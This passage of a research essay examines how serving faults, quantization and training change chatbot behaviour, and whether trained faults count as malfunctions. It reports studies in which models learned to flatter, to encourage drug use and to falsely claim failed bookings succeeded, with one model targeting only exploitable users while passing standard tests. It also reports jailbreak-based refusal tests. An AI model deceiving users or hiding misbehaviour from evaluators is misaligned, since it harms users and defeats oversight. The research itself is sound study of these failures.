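Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

independent questions for each version. The first bracket sets the risk of a false alarm and the chance of detection, and the second measures how much individual answers vary.

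A fault that affects only some requests can be far harder to detect. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in its worst hour. The table uses an invented figure of 20 percentage points for the accuracy lost on affected requests.

| Fault | Average accuracy | Questions needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Every request loses 3 points | 77% | about 2,900 |
| 16% of requests lose 20 points | 76.8% | about 2,600 |
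| 0.8% of requests lose 20 points | 79.84% | about 980,000 |

In the last row the average falls by only 0.16 points. A tester who sends 100 independent requests has a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) of never reaching a faulty server. A tester who does reach one will still get a correct answer from it 60% of the time in this example.

Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number needed, because neither version then gets a harder set. If the old version correctly answers 4% of the questions that the new one gets wrong, and the new one correctly answers 1% that the old one gets wrong, about 430 questions are enough to detect the three-point fall in accuracy. The reduction is smaller when answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

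#### When requests are not independent

These calculations treat requests as independent, but Claude's "sticky" routing tends to keep a conversation on one server. If a tester sends all 100 requests in one conversation that never moves, the chance of missing a 0.8% fault rises from 45% to 99.2%, because every request samples the same server. If that server is faulty, the whole service appears to have lost 20 points.

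Sticky routing can therefore make a change appear where there was none, as well as hide a real one. Someone who tests a healthy server on Monday and a faulty one on Tuesday may conclude that the company changed the model overnight, when the fault had been there for weeks. Over many conversations, these errors partly cancel out, but the test still needs more questions. In the 16% example, it needs about 4,600 questions per version instead of about 2,600 if the questions come in conversations of 50 that each stay on one server. Starting a new conversation for every question helps, unless the router also keeps each customer on the same servers.

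Counting similar questions as independent makes the error margin too small. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests two of three tendencies with 30 questions each, worded six ways, for 180 prompts per tendency. Kaplan counts these as only 30 independent units, because a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. Kaplan cites research that found typical published error margins to be 40 to 60% too small. The paper also recommends testing an unchanged model against itself to show how large a difference can arise by chance, and stating how large a change a negative result could have missed. Neither the Claude Code analysis nor the BridgeBench comparison followed these recommendations.

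### From a difference to a cause

Even a perfect measurement of a model's outputs may fit several causes. A lower effort setting, a bug that deletes reasoning and training that favours quick answers could all make Claude edit files without reading them. The timing of a decline can also mislead investigators. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even if three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers were noticeably worse. If a company reduced the default reasoning of such a model, users would notice a decline that day and blame the setting, although training had introduced the fault earlier.

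Outsiders can narrow down the cause most when a model's weights are public. If a hosted Llama model's output differs from that of the weights Meta published, new training by Meta can't be the reason, since those weights haven't changed. The host must have altered the weights, run them differently or added instructions. An auditor can then run the published weights with likely settings, such as lower precision or a lower temperature, and see which one reproduces the host's output. This isn't possible for Claude or GPT-6, whose weights are secret.

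Outsiders can check a reseller of a closed model against the developer's own API. *KBF* (2026) describes a test of this kind, based on the limits of what each model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, though so few checks are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 17%. The test can't reveal a fault in the official API, because that API is the reference.

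Version labels help rule out new weights, as long as they are accurate and complete. If the old version is still available, a tester can run both on the same day and avoid comparing a busy week with a quiet one. But one label can cover more than one model. Claude Code passed some requests for Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators had to search the logs to find which model had answered each task. Without those entries, they might have mistaken a change in how often requests went to Opus 4.8 for a change in Fable 5.

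When several services host the same model, outsiders can usefully compare them even if the model's weights are secret. In 2025, for example, two of Claude's serving bugs appeared only on Anthropic's own service. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure between June and December 2025 but none in a dated version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service. This suggests a change at Azure, if both services were running the same version.

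A careful outsider can sometimes identify the host or product at fault, but the rest of the diagnosis usually depends on the company's records. In one case, the user could see only the facts Claude had invented, while bcherny could see that the user's requests had all run at high effort and that Claude had written no reasoning on the turns where it invented them.

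## Experiments that vary serving or training alone

Companies and customers investigating an incident usually have to separate the effects of several changes. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can change one thing and keep everything else fixed. When they keep the weights and vary the batch size or numerical precision, many individual answers change but average behaviour usually stays about the same. The main exception among serving changes is compression, which stores a finished model's weights in fewer bits and can make the model consistently more or less likely to refuse requests. When researchers vary the training instead, behaviour tends to shift in the direction the training favoured.

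### Why one question gets many answers

At a temperature of zero, a question should always get the same answer, but in practice rounding often changes it. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits of every number might compute a token's raw score by adding 10.0 and seven copies of 0.04. If it starts with 10.0 and adds the rest one at a time, it rounds 10.04 back to 10.0 at every step and ends with 10.0. If two parts of the chip add four numbers each, they get 10.0 and 0.16, which add up to 10.2 after rounding. The exact sum is 10.28. If a rival token scores 10.1, the way the chip groups the additions determines which token wins.

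Batch size affects how a chip divides such sums. On a busy server, each part of the chip can work on a different request, but on a quiet one the kernel may split one request's sums among parts that would otherwise be idle. Dividing the sums differently can change the answer when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines points out that a GPU gives identical results when it repeats the same multiplication on the same data, which is evidence against many programmers' explanation that answers vary because the parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order.

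Thinking Machines tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

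That result is strong evidence about the cause, because the model, prompt and temperature stayed the same. It also means that two different answers at a temperature of zero don't indicate a fault. Most services accept this variation because preventing it slows them down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another popular serving program, built on the same work to offer repeatable answers.

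### How much precision matters

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how rounding affects test scores. They ran four open models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems. The 16-bit format is bf16, which Claude's servers also used when one of their sampling bugs arose.

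| Model | AIME, 16-bit | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation. The two DeepSeek models varied most, probably because they reason at length before answering, so an early difference has more text to affect.

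A variation of nine points on 30 problems amounts to fewer than three answers. The share of heads in 30 coin tosses varies by about as much. On MATH500, the same model varied by only one point. This would be expected if rounding makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, because these changes cancel out better over more questions.

Rounding changes an answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) made two 16-bit formats agree more often by recalculating the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic only when the leading tokens were close. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points. The method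 stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more, where most of the error came from earlier in the calculation.

### When the changes cancel out

Compression makes larger rounding errors than these, but its effects can cancel out too. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines models that choose the better of two answers, including the reward models that developers use in training. If m is the margin by which the original model prefers one answer, and compression adds a random error of typical size σ, the chance that the choice flips is

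P(flip | m) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ(−z) is the chance that a standard normal random number falls below −z. An exact tie flips half the time, a margin of σ about 16% of the time, and a margin of 2σ about 2%. In all 30 combinations of reward model and compression method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below 2σ.

The same study compressed a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 4 bits and used it as a judge. Compression changed 6.37% of its decisions, but its accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points, because 96 changes corrected a mistake and 94 introduced one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically differ by about 14, the square root of their total. They differed by two, so there is no sign of a systematic effect on accuracy.

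*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) likewise found that decisions changed mostly where the original model was unsure. One model gave its top answer less than 70% probability on 16.3% of the test questions. Those questions accounted for 86% of the changed decisions under one 4-bit format and all of the changed decisions under one 8-bit format.

#### Batching and refusals

When a model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, they may be synonyms, or one may refuse a dangerous request and the other answer it. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch size affects which output the model gives. Three small models answered the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32 at a temperature of zero. An automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the results on tests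 of knowledge and reasoning. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others came from scoring mistakes, such as counting a reworded refusal as a different decision. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

In a larger test of 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. When Kadadekar varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards compliance. The results went in opposite directions and the numbers were small, so there is little reason to think that batching generally makes models less safe. But Kadadekar showed that batching caused the individual changes. Of 55 prompts whose labels had changed before, 22 had their labels change again with ordinary kernels and none did with batch-invariant ones.

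Random errors can still shift an average if more of the close decisions fall on one side. Suppose a model barely refuses 100 prompts and barely answers 50, and rounding flips 40% of both groups. It now answers 40 prompts that it used to refuse and refuses 20 that it used to answer, so it has become more compliant overall. This might explain some of the differences between models, though Kadadekar did not test it.

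### Compression that changed refusals

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization, a serving choice, did shift behaviour consistently. Kaya compared three models with 3 to 4 billion weights to their compressed versions on the same prompts. One test used jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Another gave each model a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. Those tokens came from a copy of the same model, altered to stop it refusing. A judge model classified the replies.

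| Model and test | Stored as | Labels that changed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | Default 4-bit | 16.8% | 10.3 points less compliant |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format | 11.5% | 2.5 points more compliant (could be chance) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reply begun for it | Default 4-bit | 18.0% | 6.2 points more harmful |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reply begun for it | Q4_K_M | 15.8% | 1.2 points less harmful (could be chance) |
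| Qwen2.5-3B, reply begun for it | 8-bit | 9.6% | 0.7 points more harmful (could be chance) |

In the default 4-bit format, 54 of Llama's 400 answers changed towards refusal and 13 towards compliance, a difference of 41. Chance would typically produce a difference of about eight. The size of Qwen's shift is less certain. Kaya also labelled replies by hand and estimated an increase of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

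Kaya next tested whether any error of that size would have had the same effect. Six versions of Llama with random errors as large as the real ones ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more, averaging close to zero. Halving the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, and reversing the error's sign made it 3.7 points more compliant, though chance alone could explain that increase. The direction of the shift therefore depended mainly on the particular pattern of rounding.

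Compression can behave differently from batching, partly because the two produce different kinds of rounding error. Errors from batching change with the load on the server, so they push different requests in different directions. Compression rounds each weight once, and the same errors then affect every reply, as the effects of a small, unplanned round of training would.

A user could easily mistake the compressed Llama for one its developer had retrained to be more cautious, because it wrote normal refusals and refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Routine quality checks might also miss the problem. At half the real compression error, the model still gave ordinary text almost the same probability as the original did.

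Such shifts don't always occur. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) compressed the larger Qwen3.6-27B to several sizes, down to about one bit per weight, and its refusal rate stayed at 98%. Ferrara also measured how often its answers contained stereotypes. When a judge model from the same family rated the answers, this rate rose from 4.2% at about five bits per weight to 7.8% at about one. With an independent judge, the figures were 23.8% and 26.6%, with little change after the first step. It is therefore uncertain whether stereotyping increased with compression.

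These experiments on batching, precision and compression show that a serving change can alter refusals. None of them measured flattery or agreement with false beliefs, so they don't show whether a serving change could accidentally produce sycophancy.

### Training on simulated approval

Months before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by language models. Each round of training used ratings of the latest version's replies.

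Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. It also learned to say that a booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed, since the users couldn't see the error. It became more willing to agree with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

The researchers then changed the feedback so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. A training change can therefore be as hard to find with general tests as a serving fault that affects 2% of requests.

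Attempts to prevent the harm often failed. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful advice. When another model filtered out conversations it considered harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but began to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what such ratings can do but don't measure how often real people give them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined real preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap rose to 23.4 points for false claims about moral or personal matters. In a dataset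 from annotators in five countries, it was −2.3 points, which means they slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Whether ratings reward misplaced agreement therefore depends on who gives them and what question they are asked.

### Training for warmth and agreement

Developers can also cause sycophancy when they train for something that sounds harmless. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the answers in real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and tested them on questions about facts, conspiracy theories and medicine. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than those of the original models.

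| What the user's message contained | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

To check whether any further training would have reduced accuracy, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals or better. Warmth is therefore the likely cause, although the warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways.

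The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored similarly on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests would have found little wrong, just as OpenAI found little wrong before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the reward. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked a language model to write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rules favoured agreement anyway, including one under which the judge would reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps, some on rules that promoted a value and others on rules that promoted its opposite.

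The models trained to show the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 37.9% for models trained with a neutral reward and 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The gap between the values and their opposites grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to just under 3 after 1,000, when it had the same direction for all 20 values. But the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy. For 20 values chosen at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others.

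*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward answers. For example, if 20% of a model's answers flatter the user but 30% of its top-scoring ones do, training pushes it towards flattery. Rewarding kindness can therefore make a model more flattering if the kindest answers also tend to flatter.

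Training can also limit sycophancy. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes fine-tuning three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic examples. Adjusting certain internal signals during that training reduced the resulting sycophancy by up to 62%. The less sycophantic models did not consistently refuse harmful requests more often, so fixing one behavior may not change another.

### Sycophancy without new weights

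A developer can also make a model more agreeable without training it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them commercial, by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question. The profile raised the rate of wrongful agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. That is more than twice the gap that opposite scoring rules had produced in the small Llama, though the comparison is rough because the models differed. Every model became more agreeable, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect came from the match between profile and user.

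That experiment supports OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's flattery worse in April 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues also used a system prompt asking for warmth to reproduce some of the errors they had found in models trained to be warm, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with training.

Serving software can also change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations as it runs. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes experiments that added a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations of Gemma and Qwen models as they answered. The patterns came from critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a method designed for that purpose in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. If a company added or removed such a pattern in its serving software, users could see the model's character change even though its weights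 had not.

These changes were deliberate. A random fault could produce a pattern with such a specific effect, but that is unlikely. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding had moved both affected models along an internal direction linked to refusal. But some compressed versions moved the same way without behaving differently, so the movement doesn't fully explain the change in behaviour.

### What separates serving effects from training effects

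| What researchers varied | Effect on behaviour | What removed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Scattered changes, mostly in close decisions | Kernels with a fixed order of addition |
| 16-bit arithmetic on different hardware | Scattered changes, largest in long answers | 32-bit arithmetic, almost entirely |
| 4-bit compression | Scattered changes, sometimes with a consistent shift | The original weights or, in two cases, another 4-bit format |
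| Ratings or examples used in training | A shift towards what the training favoured | The earlier weights |
| A user profile in the prompt | A shift towards agreement | Leaving out the profile |

Scattered changes are good evidence against a deliberate training goal, since training pushes many answers in the same direction. A consistent shift is weaker evidence for training, because compression and prompts can produce one too. The most reliable evidence comes from finding what makes the behaviour disappear. For example, if extra refusals look like a new policy but stop when an engineer loads the original 16-bit weights, the compression caused them.

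Checking whether the behaviour spreads to unrelated prompts is less useful, because a problem that affects only a few users may still come from training. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on ordinary conversations and got more errors in medical answers, and Williams and colleagues often saw a habit learned in one setting appear in others. But the model that had learned from the 2% of users misbehaved only with people like them, and in an outside test of OpenAI's goblin habit, a persona's favourite words hardly spread beyond the persona.

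Numerical errors can also disrupt training, because reinforcement learning uses serving software to generate the answers it scores. When Thinking Machines trained a small model this way, slight numerical differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that updated the weights made the reward collapse partway through. Training went smoothly when both produced identical numbers, or when the researchers corrected for the difference. If a company released weights from such a failed run, the fault would appear on every server that ran them, even though it began with rounding errors.

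### From small models to large services

Some of these findings should apply almost directly to commercial chatbots, because all large services round numbers and process requests in batches, and the Feynman experiment used a model with 235 billion weights. But many of the tests ran at a temperature of zero, while chatbots usually sample at random. At a temperature of zero, a drop in the probability of "know" from 49.75% to 46.64% can change the answer. With sampling, the same drop makes the word about three percentage points less common, which a user would never notice.

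The compression results are harder to apply to commercial models. Two 4-bit copies of one small model behaved differently, so no experiment on a small model can predict how a compressed commercial model will behave. Companies can also use more careful methods that Kaya did not test, such as training a model to tolerate compression. Companies rarely publish the precision they use, so customers usually can't check it. Kadadekar and Kaya both recommend testing the exact version that users will get, which a company can do by giving it and the original the same prompts.

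The evidence on training is stronger for large models, since warmth training damaged GPT-4o as well as small open models. The size of the effect in a real product is still uncertain, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained only for warmth, while a company combines many rewards, some of which may discourage sycophancy. Commercial models also differ widely to begin with. Without any profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested wrongly agreed with users at rates from 0.2% to 47.9%.

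## Whether a trained fault is a malfunction

Anthropic's engineers called the error that removed Claude's best tokens a bug, and Willison called GPT-4o's flattery a "personality bug", but the word implies a different standard of correctness in each case. Claude's servers produced text that its weights would not have produced if run correctly. GPT-4o's servers ran its weights correctly, as far as anyone knows, but the answers were not what OpenAI wanted. Philosophers have examined similar cases in software, tools and organs, and their distinctions help to classify the bad habits a model learns in training.

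### Two standards of correctness

Suppose a programmer wants to multiply two numbers but writes a plus sign. Given 3 and 4, every copy of the program returns 7 instead of 12. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) use a similar example to argue that the copies don't malfunction, because each one does exactly what its code specifies. The mistake is in the design, and the designer is responsible for it.

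The flattering GPT-4o was like that program. An engineer who compared its replies with those from a trusted reference program would have found nothing wrong, because the same weights would have flattered people in the reference program too. The engineer would have needed a separate statement of what the replies should have been to find the fault.

A reply can also depart from the weights and be better for it. Compression, for example, corrected some of the original model's mistakes.

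If Floridi and colleagues' argument is applied strictly, very few faults count as malfunctions. They blame the compiler when it mistranslates correct code. But a compiler is software too, so by the same reasoning its copies only do what their code specifies. The compiler bug behind Claude's missing tokens would then be a design error, like a badly chosen reward, and only broken hardware would count as a malfunction.

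The philosophers de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that this argument overstates how much control engineers have. Modern software is too complex for anyone to find every fault, and many parties create and run it. Its performance can therefore get worse without a hardware failure or a design error. The reply seems even stronger for a language model, since nobody writes its weights by hand.

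Floridi and colleagues do allow a looser sense in which a whole design can "misfunction". The design must have a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and a comparable design must be able to do the same job without that effect. They give the example of a kitchen range that cooked well but scorched the floor. In their view, car exhaust doesn't count as long as no comparable car can run without producing it.

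By this test GPT-4o's flattery was a misfunction, since the previous version did much the same work with less flattery. The small differences that rounding makes in a chatbot's answers probably don't qualify yet, because companies could remove them only by making their services slower. If removing them no longer slowed the services, they could reasonably count as a fault.

### Dispositions that something hides

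A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. But a glass wrapped in packing material still seems fragile, even though it wouldn't break if struck. Philosophers say the packing masks the disposition.

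An object can also mimic a disposition it doesn't have. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates that sound might tear the dish apart on hearing it. The dish would then break if anyone struck it, even though it isn't fragile.

The bug that dropped Claude's most probable token masked one disposition and mimicked another. In the example about the capital of France, the faulty sampling code discards "Paris", which masks the model's disposition to answer correctly. It also mimics a strong disposition to answer "Lyon", though the weights make that answer unlikely. An engineer can reveal the real dispositions by running the same weights with working sampling code.

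OpenAI's instruction to GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins is also a mask. Packing protects the glass from the blow, but the instruction works only if the model uses its weights to process and follow it. Training gave the model tendencies both to mention goblins and to follow instructions, and in Codex it usually follows the instruction.

The philosopher Sungho Choi would say instead that the wrapped glass lacks the disposition to break when struck and has only the disposition to break when struck without the packing. Similarly, GPT-5.5 in Codex would have only a disposition to mention goblins when nobody forbids it. Both descriptions predict that the goblin mentions will return if OpenAI removes the instruction, but they differ over whether a thing's surroundings can change its dispositions. The philosopher David Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature always have the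 same dispositions. If he is right, GPT-5.5 has the goblin habit in Codex just as it does elsewhere, because the weights are the same.

The question is harder when training itself provides the mask. Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, so that the habit and the restraint were both in the weights. Choi argues that nothing inside an object can mask that object's dispositions. Choi would say that a glass with a fragile structure isn't fragile if a built-in mechanism changes that structure on impact. Several other philosophers disagree. Investigators can test a language model with unusual prompts or a little further training. If either easily brings the habit back, there is good reason to say that the habit was there all along.

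### What a chatbot is for

Whether a thing malfunctions depends not just on its dispositions, or what it would do, but on what it is supposed to do, which philosophers call its function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) derives a thing's function from its history instead of its present abilities, so a can opener that can't open any can is still a can opener, though a defective one.

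In Millikan's account, a thing can get a "proper function" in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things and exist because they did a certain job, as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Or it may be made by something whose job was to bring about a result by making such things. Karen Neander, whom Floridi and colleagues quote, similarly holds that a body part malfunctions when it can't do what natural selection selected it for.

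One flattering reply doesn't show that a chatbot is malfunctioning, because even things that work properly sometimes fail, as when a well-made missile misses. The chatbot is malfunctioning if it gives frank answers less reliably than it should, and whether it does depends on what determines its function.

#### The training reward

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection. Weights that reduce prediction errors tend to survive, just like traits that help an animal reproduce, so the weights' function is to reduce those errors. The comparison isn't exact, because training adjusts weights in a useful direction while mutations are random. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to later training. After the first stage, a model's function is to predict the next token. Training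 on human feedback can add the function of giving appropriate answers, because the appropriateness of its answers helps explain why the model has its current weights.

By this standard, GPT-4o's flattery was arguably a success. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a developer may train a system to satisfy users or sound agreeable. OpenAI rewarded answers that users liked, and the new weights existed partly because they produced such answers.

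The goblins may be a different case. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping explains why hearts exist, while the thudding is a by-product. The goblins were likewise a by-product of training, not a function, if OpenAI's reward favoured playfulness and playful answers happened to mention goblins.

Millikan's second route to a function supports the opposite conclusion, that GPT-4o malfunctioned. Developers create a reward to produce a useful assistant, so the resulting weights can inherit that purpose. Millikan notes that a producing device sometimes works under abnormal conditions and makes things that can't do their job. This fits a reward meant for helpful answers that flattery could also earn. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) likewise distinguishes a model's immediate function of predicting tokens from its broader functions, and describes raters who rank answers by explicit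 norms.

In judging whether a model has malfunctioned, the purpose of the reward is a better standard than the behaviour the reward happened to favour. Developers do choose bad rewards, and they replace them when they find out. If a model's function were simply to do whatever earned high scores, no reward could train it to do the wrong thing.

#### The specification and the user's purpose

A developer's published specification is the clearest public record of what its training was meant to achieve. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update, so the company did not invent that standard after the complaints. But a specification may not cover a habit as odd as mentioning goblins, and a company may not follow its own specification. If managers put engagement first, as the New York Times reported, flattery may have served OpenAI's actual aim even though it went against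 the Model Spec.

Floridi and colleagues trace disputes about malfunction to gaps between the designer's intention and the user's purpose. A telephone that makes a poor doorstop isn't defective, because telephones aren't meant to be doorstops. But they treat both the designer's intention and common usage as guides to a thing's proper use. So many people asked ChatGPT for personal advice that giving sound advice had arguably become part of its function, regardless of what OpenAI had planned.

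Users' purposes vary too much to be the only standard for calling something a malfunction. Praise helps a user who wants a birthday toast but harms one who is about to invest $30,000 in a bad idea.

| Standard | Claude's best token dropped | GPT-4o's flattery | Goblins in explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the weights would give | Fault | Correct | Correct |
| What the reward favoured | Fault | Success | Success or by-product |
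| What the developer specified | Fault | Fault | Unclear |
| What the user wanted | Usually a fault | Depends on the request | Depends on the user's taste |

### A disposition that is also a defect

There is a strong case that the flattery was GPT-4o's own disposition. It appeared in many unrelated conversations and would have appeared on any server that ran the updated weights correctly. People could also use it to predict how the model would respond to a new bad idea. Even if the model needed encouragement from the launch prompt, it was still disposed to flatter people when given a prompt like that.

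The case for calling the flattery a defect is also strong. It went against OpenAI's specification, made advice less reliable, and was avoidable. The word "defect" could mislead if it suggested that the fault had covered up a frank GPT-4o, since running the updated weights more carefully would not have produced franker answers. But a thing can be defective without having a sound version hidden inside it, like a can opener made with a badly shaped blade.

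A trained fault can therefore be both a disposition of the model and a malfunction, just as a malformed heart's irregular rhythm is both characteristic of that heart and a malfunction. Treating GPT-4o's flattery as a disposition helps to explain and predict it, while treating it as a defect gives OpenAI a reason to remove it. The wrong answers that Claude's sampling bug produced were a defect of the service but not a disposition of the model. A habit such as writing at length, by contrast, may be a disposition that comes from the weights and suits its purpose well.

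### Whether character belongs to the weights or the whole system

So far, "the model" has mostly meant the weights. On one view, a chatbot's character is in its weights alone, and the rest of the system helps or hinders its expression. On the other, the character belongs to the whole deployed system, including its prompt, memory and servers.

The goblin habit supports the first view, because it appeared in different products that used GPT-5.5's weights. If Lewis is right, identical weights should also have identical dispositions. But some dispositions seem to depend on a thing's surroundings. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that a key can lose its disposition to open his front door when someone changes the lock. Similarly, a chatbot's tendency to flatter a particular user may depend on what its memory contains about that person.

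#### What a user talks to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. His argument relies on "quasi-beliefs" and doesn't require consciousness. A system has quasi-beliefs if people can interpret its behaviour as though it believed something. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers as saying that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

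*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises Chalmers's three objections to the idea that users talk to the model. A model is an abstract object that need not run anywhere, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. Hardware is a poor candidate too, since several servers may handle one conversation and one chip may handle many conversations. Chalmers settles on the "thread", a series of runs, each taking over the conversation history from the last. A thread is spread over many machines, but so is an online shopping cart, an example that *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* attributes to Chalmers.

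Claude Code's deletion of earlier reasoning damaged what users were talking to, on the thread view, because the history connects one step to the next. On the weights view, Claude was unchanged but had less information to work with.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation, and calls the apparent partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". In Birch's view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also passes forward much intermediate information. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token to predict the next one, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). But a server can recompute this information from the text and the weights, as Claude's servers do after a long break, so the number of links alone doesn't refute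 Birch.

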